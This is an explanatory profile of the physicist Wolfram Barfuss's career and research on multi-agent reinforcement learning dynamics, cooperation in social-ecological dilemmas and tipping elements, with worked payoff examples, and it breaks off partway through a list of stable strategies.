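# Wolfram Barfuss: a career from climate-impact physics to multi-agent AI

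## Who is Wolfram Barfuss, and where has he trained and worked?

Wolfram Barfuss is a German physicist who studies how groups of learning individuals come to cooperate, or fail to. He holds a tenure-track professorship at the University of Bonn and leads a modelling group at the university's Center for Development Research (ZEF, from its German name). The individuals in his models can be people, states, cities, companies or households, according to *Investigating Collective Action* (2023), the university's announcement of his appointment. The equations for how they learn come largely from artificial intelligence, which led Barfuss, who trained at a climate institute, to write papers with AI researchers.

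Throughout the work, Barfuss's group asks whether humanity is "intelligent enough to maintain our life-support system", a question it poses on its page, ZEF's *Integrated System Modeling (MODEL)*, along with the hope of a good life for all. Barfuss (2025) shortens this to "Are we smart enough for the good life?" in the lecture slides *Collective Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Sustainability Economics*. Scientists have reported the danger to that system since the 1970s, with growing certainty, and have proposed remedies such as rapid decarbonisation, but too few people have acted at once. Barfuss therefore studies collective intelligence, and wants to know when clever individuals behave stupidly as a group.

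The dates below come from Barfuss's February 2024 curriculum vitae, except for the start of his first degree. That date and the names of the host laboratories come from the career list on the University of Bonn's *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Wolfram Barfuss* page.

| Dates | Institution | Position or degree |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2010 – Sep 2013 | University of Erlangen-Nuremberg | BSc in physics |
| Sep 2013 – May 2015 | University of Erlangen-Nuremberg | MSc in physics |
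| Sep 2013 – Mar 2014 | University College London, Department of Computer Science | Visiting researcher |
| Jun 2015 – Jul 2019 | Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research | Research scientist; doctorate in theoretical physics from Humboldt University Berlin, July 2019 |
| Oct – Nov 2016 | Stockholm Resilience Centre | Visiting researcher |
| Aug 2019 – Sep 2020 | Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, Leipzig | Research scientist, Jost Lab |
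| May 2020 – Mar 2021 | University of Leeds, School of Mathematics | Research fellow, Mann Lab |
| Apr 2021 – Jan 2023 | Tübingen AI Center, University of Tübingen | Research scientist, Bethge Lab |
| Since Feb 2023 | University of Bonn | Argelander professor |

The Leipzig and Leeds posts overlapped from May to September 2020. After the doctorate, Barfuss also stayed on in Potsdam as a guest researcher, and held a similar position at Princeton from 2020 to 2022. Both guest positions were part of the Earth Resilience and Sustainability Initiative, a joint venture of the Potsdam institute, Princeton and the Stockholm Resilience Centre. Barfuss was a founding member, according to ZEF's faculty profile, *Wolfram Barfuss*.

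### Two papers from the student years

Barfuss took electives in computer science and complex systems during the first degree, and in philosophy and economics during the second. Complex systems science is the study of how large-scale patterns arise from many interacting parts. Two papers with roots in this period are examples of it, though neither is about climate or cooperation.

In the first, *Parsimonious Modelling with Information Filtering Networks* (2016), Barfuss, Massara and colleagues asked how to work out which stocks move together when the price record is short. Barfuss's three co-authors, including Tomaso Aste, belonged to the London department he had visited. A full statistical description of 300 stocks has 45,450 parameters, and with little data many of them describe noise. The method therefore keeps only a sparse network of links. It starts from four strongly correlated stocks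 and adds the rest one at a time, linking each to three stocks already in the network. For 300 stocks, this leaves 894 links. The structure also breaks one large calculation into many small ones on groups of three or four stocks, whose results the computer adds and subtracts.

The test used daily returns of 342 US stocks from 1997 to 2012. With the days in random order, the method described unseen data slightly better than the graphical lasso, a standard method, when it had at least 300 days of training data, and worse when it had 50 or 100. Its main advantages were speed and simplicity, as it was about a thousand times faster and needed between a third and a sixth as many coefficients. With the days in their true order, the graphical lasso did better on average at every sample length, though mostly by less than the scatter between samples. The sparse network also did badly on artificial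 data with thirty hidden common causes.

The other paper, *Geometric effects in random assemblies of ellipses* (Lovrić, Kaliman and colleagues, 2019), still lists Barfuss in Ana-Sunčana Smith's physics group at Erlangen. It describes a simulation of identical ellipses crowding together on a plane. The program scatters 200 shrunken ellipses at random, nudges and turns them until none overlap, enlarges them all slightly, and repeats. It then divides the plane into cells, one per ellipse, each containing the points closest to that ellipse's edge. The shape of the ellipses hardly affects the cells when the ellipses are sparse, but the cells take on that shape when the ellipses are dense. These results give biologists a baseline for judging which regularities in the cells of living tissue could come from crowding alone.

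Both papers are statistical physics in a broad sense. They derive the pattern of the whole from its many parts, and they handle chance by averaging over many random cases. Barfuss later took much the same approach to learning, a subject already named in the title of the doctoral thesis, *Learning dynamics and decision paradigms in social-ecological dilemmas*.

### The post at Bonn

Bonn appoints Argelander professors at W1, the German grade for junior professors, and promotes them to a permanent W2 professorship if they pass an evaluation, according to the University of Bonn's *High Profile Professorships* page. Two other holders also have an interim evaluation, according to LIMES Institute's *Between nature and technology*. A federal and state tenure-track programme funds the first six years, which for Barfuss would run to early 2029. The posts are meant for people up to four years past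 the doctorate, and Barfuss started about three and a half years after his.

Argelander professorships combine disciplines and belong to six research areas that span the university's faculties. There were nine Argelander professors in September 2025, according to the University of Bonn's *Brilliant minds connect disciplines* (2025). Barfuss's professorship, Integrated System Modeling for Sustainability Transitions, belongs to the Sustainable Futures area. It is a chair in sustainability rather than computer science, though it draws on multi-agent AI. Barfuss is a theorist, and his colleagues at ZEF work on development and the use of natural resources.

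Barfuss's rank and employer appear not to have changed in 2026. ZEF still listed him as junior professor and group leader in November. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three affiliations for him, all at Bonn: the Sustainable Futures area, ZEF, and the Institute for Food and Resource Economics.

### The ideas behind the models

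For a portrait on the University of Bonn's *Wolfram Barfuss* page, Barfuss brought a plush neuron to represent the information processing in a single brain that feeds into collective decisions. He also remarked that models help only when they simplify; the basic model in this field is very simple.

Take two players who each decide whether to cooperate. Cooperating costs the cooperator 4. Each act of cooperation then gives 3 to both players, the cooperator included. One player's payoffs are:

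| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, because a cooperator spends 4 and gets only 3 of it back. So two selfish players both defect and earn nothing, though they would earn 2 each if both cooperated. In a *social dilemma* like this one, each actor gains by acting selfishly, but all would be better off if all cooperated. Barfuss names two motives for defecting, greed (earning 3 instead of 2 when the other player cooperates) and fear (earning 0 instead of −1 when the other player defects).

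The same slides give the general rule. In a group of N, each cooperator bears a cost c and everyone receives a benefit b, with b < c < Nb. The first inequality makes cooperating a loss for the individual, and the second makes it a gain for the group. (The slides' payoff table lists −c for a lone cooperator, which would be −4 here, but the rule gives b − c, or −1.) With ten players and the same numbers, each player gets 26 under full cooperation, and a single defector among nine cooperators gets 27, so the temptation to defect is still 1 even though the players have far more to lose if cooperation fails.

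Textbook remedies for this "tragedy of the commons" are a central authority or private ownership. Barfuss argues that neither is available for planetary commons, the services of nature on which the whole world depends. Communities often manage a local commons well from the bottom up, but that is hard to scale to the globe. The conditions under which cooperation arises without an enforcer therefore matter a great deal to his programme.

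The two-player game so far leaves out nature. In a *social-ecological dilemma*, the actors' choices also change the environment they depend on. That environment may contain a *tipping element*, a part that can shift abruptly to a much worse state and be slow to recover. For example, fertiliser run-off can turn a clear lake murky. Suppose any defection tips the environment into a state where both players stop cooperating and earn 0 from then on. A player who defects against a cooperator then earns 3 only once, while two players who keep cooperating each earn 2 every round.

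Which is better depends on the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values future rewards relative to present ones. A stream of 2 per round is worth 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + …, or 2/(1 − γ), which exceeds 3 when γ is above one third. The threat of collapse then makes cooperating the best response to a cooperator. Against a defector, the collapse comes anyway, so cooperating only adds a loss.

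This calculation assumes players who know the rules and can work out what follows. Real ones mostly have to find out. *Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error which actions bring more reward over time. The agent has a *strategy*, the probabilities with which it chooses each action in each situation, and it keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. After every move it corrects the estimate:

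new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the next situation − old estimate)

The bracket is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the reward the agent expected and what it now estimates. The learning rate α sets how much the agent adjusts its estimate in response. For example, suppose an agent expects 2 from cooperating but meets a defector and gets −1. If it ignores the future (γ = 0) and α is 0.1, its estimate drops from 2 to 1.7, and it becomes a little less likely to cooperate next time.

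In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, each affecting what the others experience. A single learner faces an environment with fixed rules, but here each agent's environment changes as the others adapt, so what worked before may fail. Geng and colleagues, including Barfuss, point out that the mathematical guarantees for single learners do not generally carry over, and learning may oscillate or break down altogether.

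The physicist's way in is to treat the learning itself as a *dynamical system*, that is, a set of variables together with a rule for how they change over time. In the game without a tipping element, let x be one player's probability of cooperating. If one averages out the luck of individual rounds and leaves out random experimenting, the equations in that paper reduce to

dx/dt = −α x(1 − x)

where α is now the rate at which the strategy changes. The minus sign is there because defecting is always better by exactly 1. From any starting point short of certain cooperation, x slides towards zero, and the same happens to the other player. Mutual defection is the attractor, the state in which learning comes to rest.

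With a tipping element there can be two attractors. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), working without Barfuss, derived in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* when cooperation in the healthy state is stable among learners. For a game like the one above, their condition gives the same threshold of one third. They also found this form of cooperation fragile, because agents that occasionally try something else at random will eventually tip the environment by accident. Above the threshold, a pair may settle on cooperation or defection depending on where it starts. The starting points that lead to a given attractor make up its *basin of attraction*, and Barfuss proposes the basin of the cooperative outcome as a measure of collective intelligence. By this measure, whether we are smart enough depends on how large the basin is and what would enlarge it.

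## What did his Potsdam doctorate study, and why did it turn to reinforcement learning?

At the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, Barfuss worked mainly with two theoretical physicists, Jonathan Donges and Jürgen Kurths. In 2008 Kurths, a mathematician by training, took up the chair of nonlinear dynamics at Humboldt University and began co-chairing one of the institute's research domains, according to the institute's *Towards order in the complex* (2009). He is now a senior adviser at both places. Donges wrote his doctorate under Kurths between 2009 and 2012, on network methods for studying the past and present Earth system. He has been deputy lead of the institute's Earth Resilience Science Unit since 2024.

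From 2013 to 2018 Donges also co-headed COPAN (Coevolutionary Pathways in the Earth system). The project studies how nature and the economy shape each other over decades and longer, and Barfuss's thesis work grew out of it. Donges co-wrote all seven papers on society and the environment that Barfuss's CV lists for 2017 to 2019, and Kurths co-wrote three. The German National Library's record of the thesis lists Kurths, Matjaž Perc and Konstantin Klemm as contributors but does not specify who supervised the thesis and who examined it. Humboldt University awarded the doctorate summa cum laude.

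### Imitators and planners

In 2017 Barfuss, Donges and two colleagues published the first model of these years, a network of resource users who each harvest a private renewable stock either gently or hard. The model did not use reinforcement learning. Users sometimes copy an acquaintance's harvesting habits, and sometimes replace an acquaintance who behaves differently with one who behaves as they do. These social processes could determine whether the stocks survived or collapsed. Spreading the resource unevenly changed the point at which collapse began.

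An imitator copies what others do now without working out how today's harvest will affect next year's stock. A paper in *Nature Communications* the following year, by Barfuss, Donges, Steven Lade and Kurths, compared three rules a planner could use to govern a tipping element: maximise economic welfare, be sustainable, or stay within a safe operating space. It found that following any one of these rules does not guarantee meeting either of the others. Maximising welfare, for example, can lead to safe and sustainable behaviour but does not always do so. Barfuss included the comparison in his thesis, *Learning dynamics and decision paradigms in social-ecological dilemmas* (2019).

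A made-up example shows how the rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a government can act cautiously and earn 1 a year at no risk, or act boldly and earn 2 a year with a 5% chance each year of tipping the environment into a ruined state that yields nothing from then on. With discount factor γ, caution is worth 1/(1 − γ) and boldness is worth 2/(1 − 0.95γ). At γ = 0.9, caution is worth 10 and boldness 13.8, so a welfare maximiser acts boldly, and the environment is ruined after 20 years on average. At γ = 0.97, caution is worth 33.3 and boldness 25.5, so the same maximiser acts cautiously.

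The other two rules, safety and sustainability, can also conflict. A policy is sustainable here if income never falls below some minimum. With a minimum of 1.5, the cautious policy is safe but not sustainable. If the minimum were 1 and the ruined state still yielded 1 a year, the bold policy would be sustainable but not safe.

Barfuss concluded that this matters especially for the climate, which may lie near the edge of the region where maximising welfare becomes neither sustainable nor safe. The conclusion is tentative because it comes from a very simple model. It still casts doubt on maximisation as an approach, including the thesis's own use of it, since reinforcement learners maximise reward.

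### Why learning took the place of evolution

Comparing governing rules leaves out the collective part of the problem, in which many actors with their own interests together change the environment. Researchers had long studied that part with evolutionary game theory. Its standard model is the *replicator equation*, in which a strategy spreads when its payoff is above average and declines when it is below. The players repeat the same game, with the same payoffs each time.

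That describes a social-ecological dilemma such as climate change poorly, because current emissions alter what everyone can earn later. A *stochastic game* fits better because it has several environmental states, and the players' actions affect which state comes next. According to the thesis, most of the evolutionary equations in use could handle only one state.

Computer scientists had designed reinforcement learning algorithms for environments that change, and these algorithms take into account where an action leads as well as its immediate reward. Economists and social scientists had also used reinforcement learning to model how people behave. In his thesis, Barfuss therefore based his approach to modelling societies in nature on the "agent-environment interface", the standard AI framework in which agents act on an environment and receive states and rewards in return.

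The drawback is that simulations are noisy. Learners choose at random according to their strategies, and the environment may respond at random too, so a modeller has to run many simulations to learn much. A remedy already existed for games with a single state. In 1997 Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin showed that a basic learning rule turns into the deterministic replicator equation when the learning steps become small. In 2003 a pair of physicists and a group of computer scientists independently derived the same equations for a more capable learner.

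After that the two fields developed separately. Physicists explored cycles and chaos but kept to single-state models, while computer scientists wrote equations for several states, mainly to help design algorithms. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018) set out to join the two fields in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, which gives a general method for averaging a multi-state learning algorithm. *Physical Review E* published the paper in 2019 as an Editor's Suggestion.

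### Averaging out the luck

The recipe starts from the learning rule of the previous section, in which an agent corrects its estimate of an action by α times the temporal-difference error. To turn these estimates into a strategy, Barfuss and colleagues let the agent choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × estimate). The *intensity of choice*, β, sets how strongly the agent favours actions with higher estimates. At β = 0 it chooses every action with equal probability, and at very high β it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate.

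Now let the agent learn something. Its estimate Q of an action becomes Q + α × error, and the exponential splits in two:

exp(β(Q + α × error)) = exp(βQ) × exp(αβ × error)

The first factor on the right is proportional to the old probability of the action. So the agent can update its strategy directly:

new probability = old probability × exp(αβ × error) / sum of the same product over all actions

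The division only makes the probabilities add up to one. Actions with a higher error than the others gain, and the rest lose.

The error still depends on what the other player happened to do. To remove this element of chance, Barfuss and colleagues imagine agents who keep their strategies fixed for a batch of rounds, store what happens, and then update once using the average error. Larger batches reduce the effect of chance. With an infinite batch, the average depends only on the strategies, the payoffs and the odds of environmental change, all of which the modeller knows. In this *deterministic limit*, an equation describes the average course of learning.

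One step by hand, with the two-player payoffs of the previous section, shows it at work. Both players cooperate half the time, the discount factor is 0, α is 0.1 and β is 1. Cooperating earns 2 or −1 with equal chance, or 0.5 on average. Defecting earns 3 or 0, or 1.5 on average. As both actions are equally likely, the player's old estimates of them are equal and cancel out. That leaves

0.5 × exp(0.05) / (0.5 × exp(0.05) + 0.5 × exp(0.15)) ≈ 0.475

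Cooperation falls from 50% to about 47.5%, and the other player moves in the same way.

How far the agents slide towards defection depends on which of the paper's three learning algorithms they use. *Q-learning* values the next state by the best action available there, while *SARSA* values it by the action the agent actually takes. *Actor-critic* learning keeps a separate estimate for the state as a whole. In the deterministic limit, Q-learning and SARSA contain a term that actor-critic learning lacks, which pulls the strategy back towards choosing at random. Barfuss and colleagues describe this as forgetting. In the example, actor-critic learners end in complete defection, while Q-learners and SARSA learners stop at about 27% cooperation, or below 1% if β is 5.

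The new part of the method applies when γ is above 0 and there is more than one state. The average error then includes the value of the next state, which depends on the value of the state after it, and so on. A computer finds these values at every step by solving a set of linear equations with one unknown per state.

If γ is 0.9 in the previous section's version of the game with a tipping element, and both players cooperate half the time, cooperating is worth about 1.1 and defecting about 1.5, so cooperation declines. If both cooperate 90% of the time, the healthy state is likely to last, and cooperating is worth about 7.1 against 2.7 for defecting, so cooperation grows. An equation for a single state would not capture this reversal. The thesis applied the method to a fuller game of this kind, which Barfuss developed further as a postdoctoral researcher.

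### Fixed points, cycles and chaos

Barfuss and colleagues first tried the equations on a two-state game of penalty kicks. The goalkeeper wins if both players pick the same side, and otherwise the kicker wins. The players swap roles depending on what one of them does. A player who picks sides at random wins half the time.

With a low discount factor (0.1) and slow learning (α = 0.02), Q-learners and SARSA learners reached this random play in about 600 steps and stayed there, at a *fixed point*. With fast learning (α = 0.8), they overshot it and kept circling around it, though they still won about half the time on average. The slow actor-critic learners showed *deterministic chaos*, in which tiny differences in the starting strategies grow, without any chance involved, until the paths have nothing in common. Barfuss and colleagues confirmed the chaos by measuring how fast neighbouring paths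 separate.

With fast actor-critic learners, one player came to win every round, while the other kept losing even though switching sides would have helped. The losing player couldn't switch because the update rule multiplies an action's old probability, so a probability that has reached zero stays there whatever the error. This result comes partly from the idealisation, since a softmax strategy with finite estimates never gives an action a probability of exactly zero.

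The other test was a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier papers. Barfuss and colleagues noticed that it is not really a social dilemma. A player who exploits a cooperator gets 10 and the victim gets 0, so taking turns earns each player an average of 5 a round, more than the 3 or 4 from steady cooperation. The players have to coordinate on whose turn it is, using the state of the environment as the signal. From one starting point, actor-critic learners did this perfectly and SARSA learners almost perfectly, while Q-learners fell well short. From another, the actor-critic learners defected in both states. Forgetting, which had helped in the penalty game, did harm here, so the best amount of it depends on the environment.

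A smaller result near the end of the paper matters most for the thesis. Barfuss and colleagues joined two games that each favour defection into one stochastic game. The learners did not cooperate in either game alone, but they did in the combined game once they gave enough weight to future rewards. Evolutionary modellers had already found that linking states in this way can make cooperation possible. The learning equations produced the same effect, which is some evidence that it does not depend on one model of how behaviour changes.

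### Do real learners follow the equations?

The 2019 paper compared the three algorithms with one another but left a comparison with noisy learning for later. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) made that comparison in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* for the simplest case, two Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a single state. They found that the equations describe learning from large batches but not ordinary Q-learning, which updates after every round.

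The gap comes from actions that an agent seldom takes. An ordinary Q-learner updates only its estimate of the action it has just chosen, so if it rarely cooperates, its estimate of cooperation can stay out of date for a very long time. The equations assume an infinite batch, in which every action appears and the agent updates all its estimates together.

With γ at 0.8, the older equations predicted that both players would settle at about 23% cooperation within a few hundred steps. In one simulation of the actual algorithm, two players who started out fairly cooperative seemed to settle on full cooperation, which lasted about two million steps. Cooperation then collapsed, and the players began to oscillate endlessly. Someone who stopped the run after a million steps would have concluded that selfish learners had learned to cooperate.

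Goll and colleagues corrected the model by multiplying each update by the probability that the agent takes that action. The corrected equations have the same resting point, but it becomes unstable above a discount factor of about 0.75 (for the settings in that simulation). When one player's estimate of the value of cooperation catches up, that player cooperates more, which raises what the other can earn by defecting. The other player then cooperates much less, and later the roles reverse. In the older equations, the discount factor has no effect in a game with one state.

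The corrected model has to track every estimate instead of just the strategies, which means four numbers instead of two in this game, and it covers only a single state. Goll and colleagues expect similar trouble in games with several states, but did not test this. The 2019 results therefore apply to batch learners and should not be read as forecasts for Q-learning in general. Barfuss co-wrote the correction, which reflects well on the research programme.

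Rudd-Jones, Perez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2026), who are outside the group, raise a broader objection in *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that methods which average out randomness capture general trends but can fail to match what actual agents do. They would keep the noise in the model and study how stable and how sensitive each agent's behaviour is. They criticise replicator dynamics and similar approximations in general, a family that includes the deterministic limit. The objection is strongest when a single run matters, such as when an agent has to meet strict safety requirements. It is weaker when the question is which outcomes attract learners at all, though even then noise can push a group from one basin of attraction into another.

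Barfuss (2024), in *Learning dynamics*, a chapter of lecture notes for students at Bonn, defends the averaging on other grounds. Pure trial and error is a bad model of people, who learn from few examples and have a mental picture of the world. Someone with a good enough picture could work out the average error without living through thousands of rounds. On this view, the equation models people better than the noisy algorithm does. But the defence relies on strong assumptions about the learner, who must know how the environment works and how everybody else currently behaves, yet not foresee how the others will learn. These assumptions may suit neighbours around a lake better than states negotiating over the climate.

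### Reinforcement learning as a planner

Barfuss also used reinforcement learning as engineers do, to search for good decisions. In 2019 he, Donges and Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam institute, joined Felix Strnad on a paper in the journal *Chaos*. They used *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network estimates the value of actions because there are too many situations to list. The learner managed the whole planet in two simplified models of the climate and the economy, and searched for paths to a sustainable future that were both ecologically safe and socially just.

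It found some, and their success depended heavily on when the manager applied a particular mix of carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. The 2018 comparison had contrasted safety limits with welfare maximisation, but here the limits were part of the task, so the learner could maximise its reward while respecting them. However, the planetary manager has no rivals, and everyone must pay its taxes.

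## How did the postdoctoral years bring the work to AI researchers?

When Barfuss left Potsdam in 2019, his thesis had already introduced a game that combines a social dilemma with a tipping element. He developed the game further with Donges, Kurths, Vítor Vasconcelos and the Princeton ecologist Simon Levin in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). That paper was about climate policy, but most of his theory papers over the next three years dealt with the learning equations themselves, and he presented much of this work at AI research conferences.

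### A commons that can collapse

In *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the Stockholm Resilience Centre describes the players as political units such as cities, states or unions of states, and cooperation as something like cutting emissions. In the lecture chapter *Dynamic Interactions* (2024), Barfuss reproduces the main result for two players, using numbers that loosely fit the climate.

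Each year a cooperator pays 5. The payment grows by a fifth, to 6, and the two players share it equally. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one cooperates, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator loses 2.

Those are the payoffs while the environment prospers. If both players defect, the environment has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, so it lasts about 50 years on average, which is Barfuss's figure for how long the world has under current policies. If only one defects, the chance is 1% a year and the environment lasts 100 years on average. If neither defects, it never collapses. After a collapse, both players receive an amount m each year whatever they do, and the chance of recovery is one in 10,000 a year.

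For a collapse that costs each player 5 a year (m = −5), Barfuss's formulas give three regimes:

| Discount factor per year | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.970 | Defect | Defect | Tragedy |
| 0.970 to 0.995 | Cooperate | Defect | Coordination |
| Above 0.995 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Comedy |

In the "comedy of the commons", each selfish player cooperates whatever the other does, so there is no longer a dilemma. The players don't need to know each other, retaliate or sign agreements, because the growing risk of collapse is enough of a penalty for not cooperating. But they must be very patient, or "immensely future-oriented", as Barfuss puts it. At a discount factor of 0.97, a payoff 23 years away counts half as much as one today, and at 0.995 a payoff 138 years away does.

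Patience alone is not enough to produce a comedy if the collapse is mild. Suppose an extremely patient player has a partner who always defects. By cooperating, the player delays the collapse from year 50 to year 100 on average, but gives up 2 a year for those 100 years, or 200 in all. Avoiding 50 years of collapse makes up for this only if the loss from collapse is more than about 4 a year. If the loss is 3 a year, no amount of patience will produce a comedy.

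Larger groups make this worse. Under the same payoff rule, a lone cooperator among ten players gives up 5, gets back only 0.6, and delays the collapse by less than six years. For cooperation to be worthwhile, the loss from collapse would have to be about 44 a year, eleven times as much as with two players. This is why the paper finds that larger groups cooperate only under a more severe threat.

In some cases, the players are better off letting the environment collapse. In the two-player version, this requires the payoff in the collapsed state, m, to be higher than the payoff from steady cooperation. For very patient players, the threshold for m is about 1, the payoff from mutual cooperation. It rises to about 2 at a discount factor of 0.98, because less patient players give more weight to the years of mutual defection before the collapse, when they receive nothing. Barfuss labels this region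 "collapse avoidance suboptimal". A planetary disaster is unlikely to fit this description, but the players act on the impact they expect.

Barfuss and his co-authors explain the danger of polarised beliefs about climate change as follows. Suppose two governments both have a discount factor of 0.99. One expects to lose 5 a year if collapse occurs, and would cooperate if the other did. The other expects to lose nothing and defects whatever happens. The first government then has no reason to cooperate, because cooperating with a defector would be worthwhile only at a discount factor above 0.995.

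The paper also used the deterministic equations for actor-critic learners from Barfuss's doctoral work to see which of these outcomes agents would learn. The comedy depends on the assumption that each cooperator slightly lowers the risk of collapse. If a single defector made collapse certain, a lone cooperator could not delay it, and defection would remain the best reply to a defector at any discount factor.

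### A related game with a way back

Geng and colleagues analysed a game of that second kind in the September 2026 paper they wrote without Barfuss. If either player defects, the environment moves to its bad state in the next round, and both players must cooperate to return it to the good state. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player a benefit of b_A in the good state, or a smaller one, b_B, in the bad state.

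The earlier discussion of this paper concerned learners who cooperate only while the environment is healthy, which is fragile. Geng and colleagues also found a sturdier pattern, cooperating in both states. It is stable when

γ > c / (b_A − b_B)

A player who defects once saves c now but loses b_A − b_B in the next round, when the players are in the bad state. They cooperate there, which restores the good state. The condition is that the loss, discounted by γ, must exceed the saving. With the values Geng and colleagues used in simulations, a cost of 1 and benefits of 5 and 2, γ must exceed one third.

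This threshold is much lower than those in the 2020 game, though the two games are hard to compare because a round in the newer one is not a year. The penalty in the newer game comes on the next round, whereas in the 2020 game it may come a century later. Players in the newer game can also repair the damage by cooperating, while those in the 2020 game can only wait for recovery. However, mutual defection is always stable in the newer two-player game, so patience can turn the tragedy into a coordination problem but never into a comedy.

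The two papers' results on group size agree. Geng and colleagues studied a version for groups of k players, where the return on contributions is r_A in the good state and r_B in the bad one. They found that cooperation in both states requires k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B). With their values of r_A = 2.8 and r_B = 1.2, even almost perfectly patient players can sustain this cooperation only in groups of four or fewer. The agreement gives some support to the older result because the environments differ so much, but the support isn't fully independent, since Geng and Chen also write with Barfuss.

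### A warning about social media

The Princeton connection also led to a very different article in PNAS. *Stewardship of global collective behavior* (2021) came partly out of the Earth Resilience and Sustainability Initiative, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Perspective*. Joseph Bak-Coleman of the University of Washington led it, and Barfuss was one of 17 authors. His name comes third because the names after Bak-Coleman's are in alphabetical order.

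Tech Policy Press' *Study of social media, collective behavior should be a crisis discipline* describes researchers' proposal to make the study of collective behaviour a "crisis discipline", like medicine or conservation science, where people have to act on a complex system before they fully understand it. The system here is human communication. The article quotes their argument that our social habits evolved in small groups of hunter-gatherers, whereas we now face pandemics and climate change on vast digital networks.

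The University of Washington's *Communication technology, study of collective behavior must be crisis discipline, researchers argue* (2021) summarises the argument that platforms design those networks to maximise engagement and profit, and that nobody, including the platforms' creators, understands how their design decisions affect collective behaviour. The researchers add that complex systems under stress tend to hold up for a while and then change suddenly, often permanently. This applies the tipping element of Barfuss's models to society. They also call on researchers and social media executives to take a Hippocratic oath to do no harm.

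In a published letter, Kang Hao Cheong and Michael Jones accepted the diagnosis but wanted an immediate return to smaller, more local networks. Bak-Coleman and Bergstrom (2021), in *Reply to Cheong and Jones*, answered that they knew of no successful voluntary reduction in the scale of social life, and that sudden shocks to complex systems are a classic cause of cascading failure. They also doubted that it would help for more scientists to speak out together, since scientists had been unusually united during the COVID-19 pandemic and had still failed to win over politicians and the public.

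The reply is persuasive about the risks of hasty restructuring, but it leaves the original call with little to propose beyond research and advice. Barfuss did not sign the reply, and the quotations in the university's release come from three of his co-authors. The article, which he wrote with 16 others, shows a position he endorsed in 2021.

### Explaining the equations to people who build agents

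Until 2018 Barfuss mostly spoke at meetings on physics, complex systems and the environment, including three spring meetings of the German Physical Society. According to his CV, in 2020 he spoke online at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS), a main venue for research on interacting AI agents, and at two workshops on learning agents.

While still in the Leipzig post, Barfuss wrote a short paper for AAMAS, *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit*. The paper explains that the deterministic equations describe agents with an infinite batch of experience, as in the doctoral work. A physicist can treat such a batch as a way to remove noise, while an AI researcher will recognise batch learning as a common technique, with the equations as its extreme case.

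In a later version of the algorithm, the agent keeps two tables of estimates. It acts on the first, which stays fixed during a batch of rounds, and updates the second after every round. At the end of the batch, it uses the second table to correct the first.

In 2021 Barfuss addressed the broader question of how to unite the various equations for learning at a symposium on multi-agent reinforcement learning organised by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). A longer paper, *Dynamical systems as a level of cognitive analysis of multi-agent learning*, followed in *Neural Computing & Applications* in 2022, after the move to Tübingen. Barfuss argues there that the equations form an intermediate level of abstraction, because they leave out the details of an algorithm but keep more of the learning process than a description of the final behaviour would.

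*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) points out that one equation can then describe both an agent with unlimited memory and an agent that learns as if it had a perfect model of its current environment. A result at this level applies to both. The difficulty is knowing which details a model can safely leave out. The later correction by Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss showed that it can't safely leave out how often an agent updates a rarely chosen action.

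### Agents that see poorly

All these equations assumed that agents know the state of their environment. Barfuss dropped that assumption with Richard Mann, whose group in Leeds he had joined in 2020. Their paper appeared in *Physical Review E* in 2022, and they presented the work at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. In *Non-linear dynamics of collective learning in uncertain environments*, Barfuss and Mann explain that their agents only partly observe the actual state, so an agent's strategy has to depend on what it sees.

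The averaging then also has to cover the chance of misjudging the state of the environment. Suppose a lake is healthy 80% of the time, and a fisher judges its state correctly nine times out of ten. A lake that looks healthy is healthy in 97% of cases, but one that looks ruined is ruined in only 69%. The value of fishing gently in a lake that looks ruined is therefore a weighted average over both possibilities, and the equations use such averages at every step.

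Imperfect perception helped in some of the cases Barfuss and Mann studied. Agents learned better outcomes faster, a chaotic learning process stabilized, or a social dilemma became milder. One possible reason is that agents who can't tell two situations apart can't learn to exploit each other in just one of them. These effects appeared in particular examples, and the 2025 paper still lists as an open question which environments generally help or hinder cooperation.

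### Noise that helps

The clearest result of these years is about the noise that the deterministic equations remove. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) asked why simple learners sometimes learn to cooperate without being designed to. Janusz Meylahn is a mathematician at the University of Twente who was also affiliated in Amsterdam. Barfuss listed the Tübingen AI Center as his affiliation, and the paper appeared a week before his post in Bonn began.

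Two agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma again and again and remember only the last round. In one version, mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection 0, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 1.5 and the victim loses 0.2. Each agent takes the action it rates highest, except that with a small probability ε it chooses at random. There are four possible last rounds and two actions, so each agent has 16 basic strategies and the pair has 256 combinations. At most three of these are stable:

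- **All-Defect:** both always defect.
- **Grim Trigger:** both cooperate only if both cooperated last time. One slip leads to defection, from which they rarely recover.
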